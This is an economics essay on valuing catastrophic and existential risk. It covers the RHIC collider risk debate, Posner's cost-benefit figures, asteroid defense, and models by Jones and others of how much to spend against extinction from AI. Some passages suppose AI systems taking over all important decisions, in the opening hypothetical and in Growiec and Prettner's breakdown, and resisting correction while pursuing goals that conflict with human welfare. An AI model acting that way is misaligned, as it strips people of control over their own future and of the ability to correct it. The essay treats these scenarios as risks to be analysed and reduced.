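Suppose AI systems permanently took over all important decisions, but people went on living and having children. This would be an existential catastrophe with no deaths or missing births to count, so the VSL would not apply. Economists couldn't infer a price from wages either, because no job exposes only the worker to a small chance of this loss.

Martin and Pindyck treat catastrophes as permanent cuts in consumption, which is one way to convert a loss into money. This method could miss the loss of control to AI systems, because those systems might also make people rich. If everyone's consumption doubled, the model would show a large gain, and it has no term for people having no say in what happens.

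Analysts could also convert the loss into equivalent deaths. The US Department of Transportation already does this for injuries, and has valued a critical one at 59 percent of a VSL. Health economists use the standard gamble to compare illnesses with death, asking patients the highest risk of dying they would accept for a cure. Someone who would accept at most a 30 percent chance of death to avoid living under permanent AI control treats that outcome as 30 percent as bad as dying. With a VSL of $10 million, lowering its probability by one in a million would be worth $3 to her, or about $1 billion in total if all Americans agreed.

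The answers would be hard to trust. A patient knows something about her illness, but "AI control" could mean anything from a comfortable guardianship to a prison, and people's answers would vary greatly depending on which they imagined. Most of those affected would also be born under AI control and never know anything else. They might not mind it, particularly if the systems in control had influenced what they wanted.

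Discounting removes most of the difference between a permanent loss and a temporary one. At 3 percent, a loss of control that ended after 100 years would cost 95 percent as much as one that lasted forever, and at 7 percent it would cost 99.9 percent as much. Freeman and Groom suggest that analysts use real options methods for irreversible outcomes, including "extinction or lock-in". These methods put a value on keeping a choice open until more is known. The passage is mainly about the environment, so they probably meant the extinction of species. For AI, this approach would give a government a reason to accept the cost of delay while it could still reverse course. To decide how long to delay, the government would still need some estimate of how bad the permanent outcome would be.

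## Earlier attempts to price extinction, for particle colliders and asteroids

Long before anyone calculated how much to spend on preventing extinction from AI, people had tried similar calculations for particle colliders and asteroids. Physicists and astronomers had published probabilities of disaster for both, so critics could multiply them by the number of lives at stake and a dollar value per life.

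### The Brookhaven collider

*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) describes how the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island strips gold atoms of their electrons and smashes the nuclei together in a ring 2.4 miles around. Before it opened in 2000, some people worried that a collision might create a strangelet, a tiny lump of "strange" matter that would convert any ordinary matter it touched into more strange matter until it had consumed the Earth. For this to happen, strange matter would have to be stable, small pieces of it would have to carry a negative charge, and the collider would have to be able to make them. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to doubt all of this.

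In 1999 Brookhaven's director asked four physicists to examine the danger. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* concluded that well-established physical laws ruled out a catastrophe. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, a team at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, was just as confident.

Both teams also looked for evidence that relied less on theory. Cosmic rays have been striking the Moon for 4.5 billion years, and if these collisions made dangerous strangelets, the Moon should be gone. Exploding stars would also be more common if strangelets were destroying them. The teams used observations like these to calculate upper bounds on the chance that RHIC would destroy the Earth during its planned ten years of operation.

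Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied these bounds by the six billion people then alive.

| Source of the bound | Highest chance of disaster | Expected deaths it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven team, least cautious assumptions | 2 × 10^-11 | 0.12 |
| CERN team, main result | 2 × 10^-8 | 120 |
| Brookhaven team, middle case | 2 × 10^-6 | 12,000 |
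| Brookhaven team, most cautious assumptions | 10^-5 | 60,000 |

Kent thought the government would never have approved RHIC if the collider had been certain to kill exactly 120 people. Yet the CERN team called its bound, which allows 120 expected deaths, "safe and stringent". In the first version of their report, the Brookhaven physicists wrote that even a bound of about 1 in 10,000, which allows 600,000 expected deaths, left "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew the comment after Kent criticized it.

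### Bounds and estimates

Alvaro de Rújula, who led the CERN team, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. Kent quotes the remark from *New Scientist* but gives no reason for it. The most sensible reason would be that 2 × 10^-8 is an upper bound on the probability of a disaster, not an estimate of it, so the actual probability could be lower.

The Brookhaven team's bounds correspond to cosmic rays making, on average, one dangerous strangelet on the Moon in its history. The Moon would still have had a 37 percent chance of surviving, so its survival doesn't show that the risk is near the bound, or that there is any risk. If the physicists' theories are right, the expected number of deaths is zero.

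Kent agrees with all this. He argues that anyone who offers a bound as sufficient reassurance should be willing to go ahead if the true risk were as high as the bound. An engineer who can show only that a bridge has less than a 1 in 10 chance of collapsing hasn't shown that it is safe to cross, even if the bridge is sound.

De Rújula's remark would therefore be a fair answer to someone who predicted 120 deaths, but it doesn't answer Kent. The theoretical argument was a better defense of RHIC, and Kent did not dispute it. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), he had identified several ways the bounds might fail and noted that none affected the theoretical argument.

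### How small a risk Kent would accept

Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime atomic bomb project, reportedly said he would have stopped the first test if the chance of a global catastrophe had been more than three in a million. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that limit would have allowed roughly 7,000 expected deaths. Hans Bethe, who worked on the problem at Los Alamos, told Kent through a colleague that Compton had probably made the number up.

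Kent looked for a less arbitrary limit in British policy on nuclear waste. The National Radiological Protection Board wanted operators to keep reducing the risk of serious harm from a waste site until it was below one in a million a year. Kent took about five deaths as typical of the accidents in question. The expected number of deaths at the limit is then

10^-6 × 5 = 5 × 10^-6 a year

Dividing this by six billion people gives a limit on the yearly risk of extinction of about 10^-15.

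To include future people, Kent assumed a steady population of ten billion, lives of 100 years and another billion years on Earth. That makes 10^17 lives, ten million times the number alive at once, so the limit falls to 10^-22 a year. He admits that this step is controversial and that its assumptions are crude.

Even the first limit depends on how one reads the radiation policy. The board's one-in-a-million figure applied to the people most exposed to a site, usually a few to a few hundred. Giving everyone on Earth the same individual protection would allow a yearly extinction probability of one in a million, a billion times Kent's limit. Kent gets his figure by assuming that the policy was meant to limit total deaths. The policy is also far stricter than a cost-benefit test, since at $10 million per life, preventing 5 × 10^-6 expected deaths is worth $50. Kent's limit is about 1,000 times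 stricter than the British accident line extended to everyone.

One objection Kent considers is that he ignores the benefits of the research, which might someday lead to a discovery that saves many lives. The chance of such a discovery, though small, could easily exceed 10^-15. Kent accepts that this might justify a looser limit, but he thinks few people would let RHIC kill 120 people for certain in return for its benefits. He also points out that the physicists had called the risk negligible, and a risk that is worth taking only for its benefits is not negligible.

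Others told him that such limits would halt science. Kent replied that nobody had shown this, and that more theoretical work and a cautious series of smaller experiments could probably have lowered the RHIC bounds a great deal. His only reply to people who think a good life involves accepting some danger was that no other value has as much public agreement as saving lives.

The most popular objection among laboratory officials was that nature already exposes us to larger risks. An asteroid ten kilometers wide hits the Earth about once in 100 million years and might kill everyone. Under the "asteroid test", an experiment is acceptable if its yearly risk of extinction is below about one in a billion. The CERN team's main bound comes to two in a billion, so RHIC would have narrowly failed the test on that bound alone.

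Kent was right to reject the test. Almost everyone now alive will die within 120 years anyway, but that wouldn't excuse a factory killing 10,000 people a year. People may also be able to deflect asteroids, in which case they don't have to accept the natural risk either.

### Posner's $50,000 lives

Kent compared deaths with other deaths, while Judge Richard Posner put a price on deaths in his book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). *The Black Hole Case* (2009), by the law professor Eric Johnson, sets out Posner's calculation for RHIC. The calculation covers ten years and discounts future amounts.

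| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Benefits of the research | $2.1 billion |
| Cost of building and running the collider | −$1.7 billion |
| Expected loss from extinction (10^-6 × $500 trillion) | −$0.5 billion |
| Net benefit | −$0.1 billion |

Posner admitted that his figure for the research benefit, $250 million a year, was arbitrary. To price extinction, he multiplied six billion people by $50,000 each and doubled the result to allow for future lives. This gave $600 trillion, or about $500 trillion after discounting.

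Posner took the chance of disaster as one in 10 million a year. According to *The Big One*, Parson's (2007) review of the book, Posner had interpolated between figures from the Brookhaven and CERN teams. Those figures were upper bounds, but he used them as estimates.

The $50,000 per life is stranger, because Posner accepted the usual values of several million dollars for ordinary risks but cut them for risks below one in a million. He reasoned that people demand less compensation per unit of risk as a risk gets smaller, and may demand none for a tiny one.

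Johnson objected that a life doesn't lose value because the risk to it is small. Someone killed by a contaminated peach loses the same life whether the odds were one in a billion or one in three. Johnson therefore used $5 million per life, which puts the loss of six billion people at $30 quadrillion, not counting future people.

The theory of the VSL supports Johnson's number, but not quite for the reason he gives. The VSL is a price per unit of risk, which changes for large risks but not for tiny ones. The person in Hammitt's example would pay almost exactly $10 to avoid a one-in-a-million risk, or $10 million per expected death. Parson cites work by Ronald Howard in which the price is constant for all risks below about 1 in 1,000.

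Posner could reply that real people ignore tiny risks, whatever the theory predicts. Parson answers that people ignore some tiny risks and exaggerate others, particularly unfamiliar dangers that they dread and can't control, and a machine that might destroy the Earth seems to be one of these.

Posner's lower price also leads to contradictions. At $5 million per life, a person would pay $5 to remove a one-in-a-million risk. If an analyst divided the same risk into ten equal parts and priced each at $50,000 per life, the total would be 5 cents. RHIC's supposed risk was one in 10 million a year, or one in a million over ten years, so the right price could depend on whether the analyst worked in years or decades.

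Posner's estimates for different catastrophes are also inconsistent. For a smaller but more likely asteroid that kills 1.5 billion people, he valued each life at $2 million and got a loss of $3 quadrillion, five times his figure for the death of everyone. In a talk reported by the magazine Reason, he put the cost of a biological attack that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion, which is also more than his figure for extinction.

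The next table repeats the RHIC calculation with both values per life, keeping Posner's other assumptions.

| Value per life | Net benefit if the chance of disaster over ten years is 1 in a million | 1 in 50 million | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | −$0.1 billion | $0.39 billion | $0.4 billion |
| $5 million | −$49.6 billion | −$0.6 billion | $0.4 billion |

At $5 million per life, closing RHIC would be worthwhile if it removed a chance of disaster greater than the break-even probability of about 1 in 125 million. The CERN team's bound of 1 in 50 million is too weak to show that the risk is below this level, but the risk is far below it if the theoretical arguments are right.

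Johnson concluded that cost-benefit analysis reveals little about such cases. He showed that raising the research benefit to $350 million a year and lowering the value per life to $35,000 turned Posner's loss of $100 million into a gain of $1.1 billion. But Posner's result was this easy to reverse only because his value per life was so low. At $5 million per life and a one in a million chance of disaster, an extra $100 million a year in benefits makes hardly any difference, and the result depends almost entirely on the probability.

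### Asteroid defense

The probability is much less uncertain for asteroids. Posner proposed a rule of thumb, described in Resources' *The case of the menacing asteroid*, that spending on prevention should equal the cost of the disaster times its probability. The United States was spending about $4 million a year on detection at the time, which he thought was too little.

Parson agreed that it was too little but criticized the rule for leaving out what the money would achieve, much as Nordhaus later criticized Weitzman's theorem. For example, if a cheap telescope could remove most of the danger, there would be no reason to spend more.

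*Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (Matheny, 2007) estimated the cost-effectiveness of a defense against extinction-level asteroids, counting the lives of future people among the benefits. *How cost effective are efforts to detect Near Earth Objects* (Newberry) later built on this estimate.

AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* takes its cost of asteroid defense from a 2010 report, *Defending Planet Earth*. That report estimated that monitoring 90 percent of nearby asteroids at least 140 meters wide, and testing a way to deflect one, would cost $250 million a year. AI Impacts also uses Matheny's assumption that such efforts would halve the extinction risk. A century of defense would cost $25 billion and, with Kent's figure of one extinction-level impact in 100 million years, would lower the chance of extinction from one in a million to one in two million. The undiscounted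 cost per life-year depends on whose lives are counted.

| Lives counted | Expected life-years saved | Cost per life-year |
|---|---|---|
| Eight billion people alive today, 40 years each | 160,000 | $156,000 |
| Ten billion people at a time for 1,000 years | 5 million | $5,000 |
| Ten billion people at a time for a million years | 5 billion | $5 |

Even in the first row, the cost is $6.25 million per death prevented, less than the American agencies' values of a statistical life. The defense would therefore pass the net-benefit test even if future generations were not counted. This result is not very secure. Kent thought the chance of extinction from asteroids might be ten times lower because people could survive an impact, which would raise the cost to $62.5 million per death. On the other hand, much of the $250 million would go toward finding asteroids far too small to end humanity, and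 the calculation leaves out the people those asteroids might kill.

Matheny also wrote that ordinary values of a statistical life would justify spending $16 billion to $32 billion a year on asteroid defense, even if humanity were going to die out within a generation. RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) contrasts this with the figure from a writer named Walsh, who valued every present and future life at $50,000 and arrived at $750 trillion a year, more than nine times what the world economy produces.

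Walsh's figure is absurd partly because of the probability behind it. He priced extinction at $150 quintillion, so spending $750 trillion a year implies a yearly chance of extinction of 1 in 200,000. Asteroids one or two kilometers wide may strike about that often, but ten-kilometer ones are hundreds of times rarer. At 1 in 100 million, the same price gives $1.5 trillion a year. No government would pay that either, but it is less than 2 percent of world output.

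Matheny's figure now looks too high as well. At $5 million per life, $16 billion corresponds to 3,200 expected deaths a year. Open Philanthropy's *Asteroid detection* reports much lower estimates. NASA predicted in 2003 that the figure for 2008 would be about 150, and the National Research Council estimated 91 in 2010. At $10 million per life, preventing 91 deaths a year would be worth $910 million a year.

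Astronomers lowered the expected number of deaths from asteroids by finding many of the large ones and calculating that they were not about to hit the Earth. Much of the earlier risk came from not knowing where the asteroids were, and telescopes were a cheap way to find out.

Governments have since spent more than they did when Posner was writing, but far less than $16 billion a year. In 2022 NASA's DART mission, which cost a little over $300 million in total, changed a small asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it. This gap doesn't prove that governments are spending too little, because $910 million a year is the value of removing all the remaining risk, which no program could do.

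### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Nobody can count colliders that have destroyed planets, so safety studies for them depend on long chains of reasoning. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argued that the probability in such a study is only the chance of disaster if the study's argument is sound. The overall chance is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

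Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is, the risk from a flawed argument alone is one in a million. The overall risk is then about 1,000 times what the report claims. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10^-40. Even if a report gave a figure that low, the same assumptions about flaws would still put the overall risk at about one in a million.

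A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and his colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if all of them got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. The CERN team's argument about strangelets had around 30 steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in each would give about a 0.3 percent chance of an error somewhere in the argument.

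RHIC's safety case did turn out to have a flaw. In 2005, five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be here to notice if it had been destroyed. Their corrected calculation put the risk below 10^-12 a year, so the flaw apparently left the safety case's conclusion true, as most flaws probably do.

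For this reason, the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed is the hardest number to choose. Ord and colleagues applied their formula to CERN's larger collider, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which critics feared might create a black hole. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15 percent. They thought it would be overconfident to assume the chance was that low without a good argument.

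An arithmetic mistake in one step of the strangelet argument doesn't make strange matter stable or give it a negative charge, but a mistake in the underlying physics could affect several steps at once. American scientists expected the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb test to produce an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but it produced 15 because their model had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

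Ord and his colleagues recommend using several independent arguments, so that one can hold if another fails. Mangano and Steven Giddings did something like this for the LHC. They argued that tiny black holes should evaporate at once, and that any that didn't should keep their electric charge, so dangerous ones made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed Earth. If both arguments failed and the black holes were dangerous, those made by cosmic rays would have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see. The protection this gives depends on how independent the arguments are, and all three rely on some of the same physics.

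Ord and his colleagues argue that this reasoning does not rule out every action. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it is just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. They also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if there were a 90 percent chance that they were wrong and the report's figure of one in a billion was right, the weighted average of the two figures would still be about one in 10 million.

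The same uncertainty affects Posner's calculation. At $5 million per life, RHIC passed the cost-benefit test only if the chance of disaster was below about 1 in 125 million. If its safety case had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below about eight in a million. Two people could agree on the price of every life on Earth and still disagree about the collider because they estimate that last probability differently.

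AI raises a different problem because no safety study puts the risk at one in a billion. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that worries about giving too much weight to tiny probabilities don't apply to AI, since the probabilities people claim are "very far from tiny". Those probabilities come mostly from experts' judgment, and correcting for possible error could lower them as well as raise them. If an expert puts the risk at 10 percent and her reasoning is flawed, the true risk could be much higher or close to zero.

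## Calculations of what to spend against extinction from AI

Economists calculate what to spend against extinction from AI by combining experts' guesses about its probability with the value of a statistical life (VSL). The Stanford economist Charles Jones has made the most detailed calculation. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), he argued that spending at least 1 percent of output a year is worthwhile in most of the cases he considered, even if future generations count for nothing.

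He starts with the pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of output to limit a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. Calculating from the VSL gives an even higher figure. At $10 million per life, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the $85,000 that the American economy produces per person in a year. Spread over two decades, the $100,000 comes to more than 5 percent of output a year.

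This kind of multiplication overstates what people would pay for large reductions in risk. The calculation also assumes that the money would remove the whole risk. Jones built a model to deal with both problems.

### Jones's model

People in the model live through one dangerous period, ten years long in the baseline, and at the end of it AI either kills everyone or doesn't. They divide their income between consumption c and spending on safety x, and choose x to maximize

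u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u(c) is their well-being during the dangerous period, δ(x) is the probability of extinction, V is the well-being they can expect afterwards if they survive, and β is a discount for time. They should keep spending until the last dollar is worth as much to them in consumption as in safety. Jones rearranges that condition into

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

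where s is the share of income that goes to safety. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, and the value of life is a multiple of a year's consumption. With consumption of $56,000 a year, a VSL of $10 million is a multiple of about 180. If effectiveness is only 0.01 and the risk is 1 percent, the product is 1.8 percent. Since the three numbers multiply, a very low value for any of them can cancel out high values for the others.

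To get a more exact answer, Jones needs to say how the risk responds to money. He assumes

δ(x) = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−αx)

The risk of extinction is δ₀ if nobody spends anything to reduce it. Spending can remove up to a share φ of that risk, with diminishing returns, and α determines how quickly. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1 percent, φ is one-half, and spending an entire year's output would eliminate half of the removable part, lowering the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. Jones also reduces the value of life to about 120 years' consumption, because he discounts the future at 1 percent a year and because a 40-year-old will have ten fewer years left to lose when the danger arrives.

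With these numbers, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. Jones also gives an approximation that is easier to follow:

s ≈ willingness to pay − 1 ÷ (ξ × T)

Willingness to pay is the value of removing all of the removable risk. It equals half of 1 percent of 120 years' consumption, or 60 percent of a year's output, since the model treats output and consumption as equal. ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that a year's output would eliminate, and T is the number of years. The baseline gives 0.60 − 0.20, or 40 percent of output. This is far too high because the approximation ignores most of the diminishing returns and the growing harm from each further cut in consumption. The approximation is more accurate for smaller amounts. At a risk of 0.5 percent, it gives 10 percent of output, compared with 8.3 percent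 in the full model.

| Change from the baseline | Best share of output |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's output eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's output eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| VSL of $5 million | 8.3% |
| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

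The share falls if safety spending is less effective than in the baseline, because the money buys less safety. It also falls if the spending is much more effective, because people can then get most of the available safety for less money.

Jones's condition for spending nothing at all is

ξ × T × willingness to pay < 1

In the baseline, the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If the risk is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, willingness to pay drops to 6 percent of a year's output and the left side drops to 0.3. Even the first dollar then buys less than a dollar's worth of safety, so it is best to spend nothing.

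### A cost counted once instead of ten times

The baseline result conflicts with Jones's figure for willingness to pay. He values removing the half of the risk that can be removed at 60 percent of one year's output. But spending 15.8 percent of output for ten years adds up to 158 percent of a year's output and removes only two-thirds of that half. People would be paying about four times what the extra safety is worth to them.

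The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The model measures the value of life in years of consumption, but it treats the income of all ten years as a single unit. It therefore counts the safety that ten years of spending would buy, and the cost of only one. When the cost counts in every year, T drops out of the condition, and spending is worthwhile only if

ξ × willingness to pay > 1

In the baseline this product is 0.3, so it is best to spend nothing. A simpler calculation gives the same result. Spending a year's output would cost each American $85,000 and lower their risk of death by 0.25 percentage points, a reduction worth $25,000 at a VSL of $10 million.

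For a ten-year period, counting the full cost has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. Jones's 15.8 percent is therefore the right answer for a risk of 10 percent, and his 8.3 percent for a risk of 5 percent. With his other assumptions, spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4 percent.

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with random values. The risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent, the removable share from 0 to 100 percent, the fraction that a year's output would eliminate from 0 to 99 percent, the VSL from $5 million to $15 million, and the dangerous period from five to 20 years. The best share of output to spend averaged 8.1 percent. It was at least 1 percent in 65.1 percent of the runs and zero in 33.1 percent. When he let the risk range up to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent.

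The 65.1 percent depends on the ranges Jones chose and on how the model counts costs, so it is not the probability that such spending is worthwhile. A wider range for the risk or a narrower one for effectiveness would change it. By a rough calculation, only about 15 percent of the runs in the main simulation would justify any spending if the cost counted in every year.

Jones repeated the simulation results in slides from August 2025. In the abstract of a chapter in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Jones still says that spending at least 1 percent of output is worthwhile in most cases, but now places the danger in the next "decade or two" instead of the next decade.

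### How likely experts think extinction is

Jones chose 1 percent as a cautious figure. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, which Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2024. The respondents' median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, and the averages were above 10 percent.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) collects estimates of the probability of extinction from AI. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the danger is exaggerated, put it below 0.01 percent. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, put it at about 50 percent, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky put it at more than 95 percent. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, gave 0.38 percent. In March 2026, the average forecast on the site Metaculus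 was a 5 percent chance of human extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk from AI over the next century at 10 percent.

The next table puts some of these numbers into Jones's model and leaves everything else at the baseline.

| Risk of extinction | Whose estimate | Best share, Jones's model | Best share, cost counted every year |
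|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | LeCun (upper limit) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.38% | Superforecasters | 5% | 0 |
| 3% | Metaculus | 27% | 3% |
| 5% | AI researchers (lower median) | 33% | 8% |
| 10% | Ord | 40% | 16% |
| 50% | Hinton | 55% | 33% |

The estimates cover different periods, most of them much longer than the ten years in Jones's baseline, so using them in the model requires an assumption about when the risk falls. If Metaculus's 3 percent is spread evenly over the years to 2100, the risk in the next decade is about 0.4 percent. Optimal spending in Jones's model would still be several percent of output at that level of risk, but it would be zero with the full cost counted. Someone who expects most of the danger to come within ten years should use the whole 3 percent.

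The probability estimates also cover different events. In a 2022 survey, machine learning researchers gave a median probability of 5 percent to extinction or "permanent and severe disempowerment". The VSL applies only to the extinction part of that risk.

Forecasting sites can't reward anyone for correctly predicting human extinction. Growiec and Prettner quote a warning that Metaculus forecasters can safely predict survival because "points won't matter if everybody dies".

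Growiec and Prettner break the probability into four steps. Transformative AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than people, has to arrive. It has to take over the important decisions. Then its goals must either conflict with human welfare from the start or come to conflict with it later, in a system that resists correction. A person who gives each step a 50 percent chance gets

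0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 19%

Breaking each total into steps is a useful way to see where two people disagree. But Growiec and Prettner chose the values for each step themselves, to match totals the experts had already given, so the breakdown adds no evidence about which total is right.

### A package of measures for the United States

Jones asks how much to spend but doesn't specify which measures to fund. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the net-benefit test to particular measures. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and they consider AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war as possible causes.

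They take most of their probabilities from Ord. Over the next century, these are 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for nuclear war, which give a combined chance of

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) = 17%

If the risk of catastrophe is constant, it is 1.85 percent per decade. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five billion people out of a population of fewer than nine billion, so each American has roughly a 1 percent chance of dying in one within ten years. That is about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

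Their measures would cost less than $400 billion over the decade. The itemized total is about $320 billion.

| Measure | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Pandemic defenses in President Biden's 2023 budget, continued for a decade | $176 billion |
| Monitoring of water and sewage for new pathogens | $122 billion |
| AI safety research and governance | $10 billion |
| Reducing the risk of nuclear war | $10 billion |
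| Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention | $1 billion |

Shulman and Thornley assume that the package would lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. This would prevent about 181,500 expected American deaths. At $7 million each, the lowest value in the US Department of Transportation's range for 2021, that is worth $1.27 trillion. They then discount this at 7 percent a year for ten years, as if all the benefits came at the end. The result is $646 billion, which is enough for the package to pass a cost-benefit test.

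Americans who are already alive would receive about 80 percent of the benefit, and that share alone would exceed the cost. Shulman and Thornley think it more reasonable to assume a reduction in risk of 0.5 percentage points, a VSL of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3 percent. Under those assumptions, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

Shulman and Thornley conclude that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter. They also think this argument is a better one to make in a democracy. A government that gave overwhelming weight to future people would have to tax people alive today heavily for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would soon remove it. Shulman and Thornley claim that a government following ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as that government would. This is plausible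 while there are still cheap measures to take, but less plausible after that.

This arithmetic avoids some of the problems of pricing extinction. A 0.1-point reduction lowers each American's risk by about 1 in 1,800, which is close to the range where multiplying by the VSL works. At 0.5 points the reduction is about 1 in 360, so the ratio of over 20 is probably somewhat too high.

However, the package could pass a cost-benefit test even if the AI research achieved nothing. AI accounts for more than half of the risk in their calculation but only 3 percent of the spending. They argue that the pandemic measures, which make up most of the package, are worth their cost even if the only benefit is a lower chance of another pandemic like covid.

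The AI research has to pass the cost-benefit test on its own. With the $7 million VSL and the 7 percent discount rate, spending $10 billion on it is worthwhile if that lowers the probability of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. That is a small reduction for a decade of research to achieve when the risk may be as high as several percent, but the calculation doesn't show that the research would achieve it.

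### How much risk faster growth is worth

Jones, as well as Growiec and Prettner, have also asked how large a risk of extinction people should accept to have AI if it would make them much richer. The answer depends on curvature, the number h in Weitzman's model, which sets how quickly an extra dollar loses value as a person gets richer. At a curvature of 1, doubling a person's consumption always adds the same amount to her well-being. Above 1, no amount of money can raise her well-being past a certain level.

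In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagined an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent each year people run it but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. People should keep running it until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because a 1 percent chance of losing ten years' consumption then cancels out the 10 percent gain. A year of life is now worth about six times a year's consumption, as in the covid calculation.

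With a curvature of 1, that ratio rises by the natural logarithm of the factor by which consumption grows. For the ratio to go from 6 to 10, consumption must grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, which takes 40 years. The total risk of extinction over those years is 33 percent. With a curvature of 2, the ratio is 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today's. It reaches 10 when consumption has grown by 57 percent, so people should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 percent.

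If the yearly risk doubles to 2 percent, people should stop when a year of life is worth five times a year's consumption. It is already worth six times, so they should never start.

In Jones's second model, people face a single risk of extinction, when they adopt the AI. With a curvature of 2, they should accept a risk of up to 4.9 percent in return for growth of 10 percent a year instead of 2 percent. Unlimited wealth would raise this only to 7.1 percent, because they are already close to the ceiling. But if AI also cut the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200, they should accept 29 percent, because extra years of life don't lose value in the way extra dollars do.

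Growiec and Prettner ask a similar question about AI that raises growth from 1.75 percent to 30 percent a year. They find that society should accept a 45 percent chance of immediate extinction if curvature is 1, but only a 0.28 percent chance at their preferred curvature of 1.5. (One sentence in the paper misprints this as 0.0028 percent.) If extinction were certain, society should accept the AI only if extinction were at least 196 years away.

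The two sets of results differ far more than the growth rates can explain. At a curvature of 2, Growiec and Prettner's limit is about 0.001 percent, less than 1/4,000 of Jones's. They set well-being to zero at the minimum consumption a person needs to survive, and their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that minimum. For an American, the minimum would be about a dollar a year. At the same curvature, this ratio makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years' consumption, whereas the VSL implies about six.

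The last column of the next table repeats their calculation with a year of life worth six years' consumption.

| Curvature | Jones | Growiec and Prettner | Growiec and Prettner, adjusted to the VSL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | Not given | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 0.001% | 7.8% |
| 3 | 1.9% | Not given | Not given |

The adjustment removes most of the extreme caution in Growiec and Prettner's results, though curvature still matters a great deal. Someone who accepts the VSL as evidence of what life is worth can't also accept their limit of 0.28 percent.

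Nobody can be sure whose curvature to use. Growiec and Prettner point out that the decision may be made by a few political leaders and company heads, who seem unusually willing to take risks. Jones adds that poor people have more to gain from growth. At a curvature of 2, someone with half the average American's consumption values a year of life at only 2.5 times her annual consumption, so a figure based on American wages doesn't represent her, and she should accept a much larger gamble.

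Growiec and Prettner also estimate that, with a curvature of 1, people would give up 87.5 percent of their consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. The figure is high partly because survivors in the model get richer by 30 percent a year, so even an eighth of their consumption soon exceeds what people consume today.

They say that even LeCun's low estimate would justify giving up at least 10 percent of consumption. But that figure comes from a scenario with about a 2 percent chance of disaster after an AI takeover. LeCun's estimate is below 0.01 percent because he thinks a takeover is very unlikely. At 0.01 percent, their formula gives about 0.2 percent of consumption a year.

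Even that would be about $200 billion if the world consumes $100 trillion a year. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, and they call the underinvestment "colossal". They may well be right, but the payments they calculate are for removing the danger completely, which nobody knows how to do.

### What the money would buy

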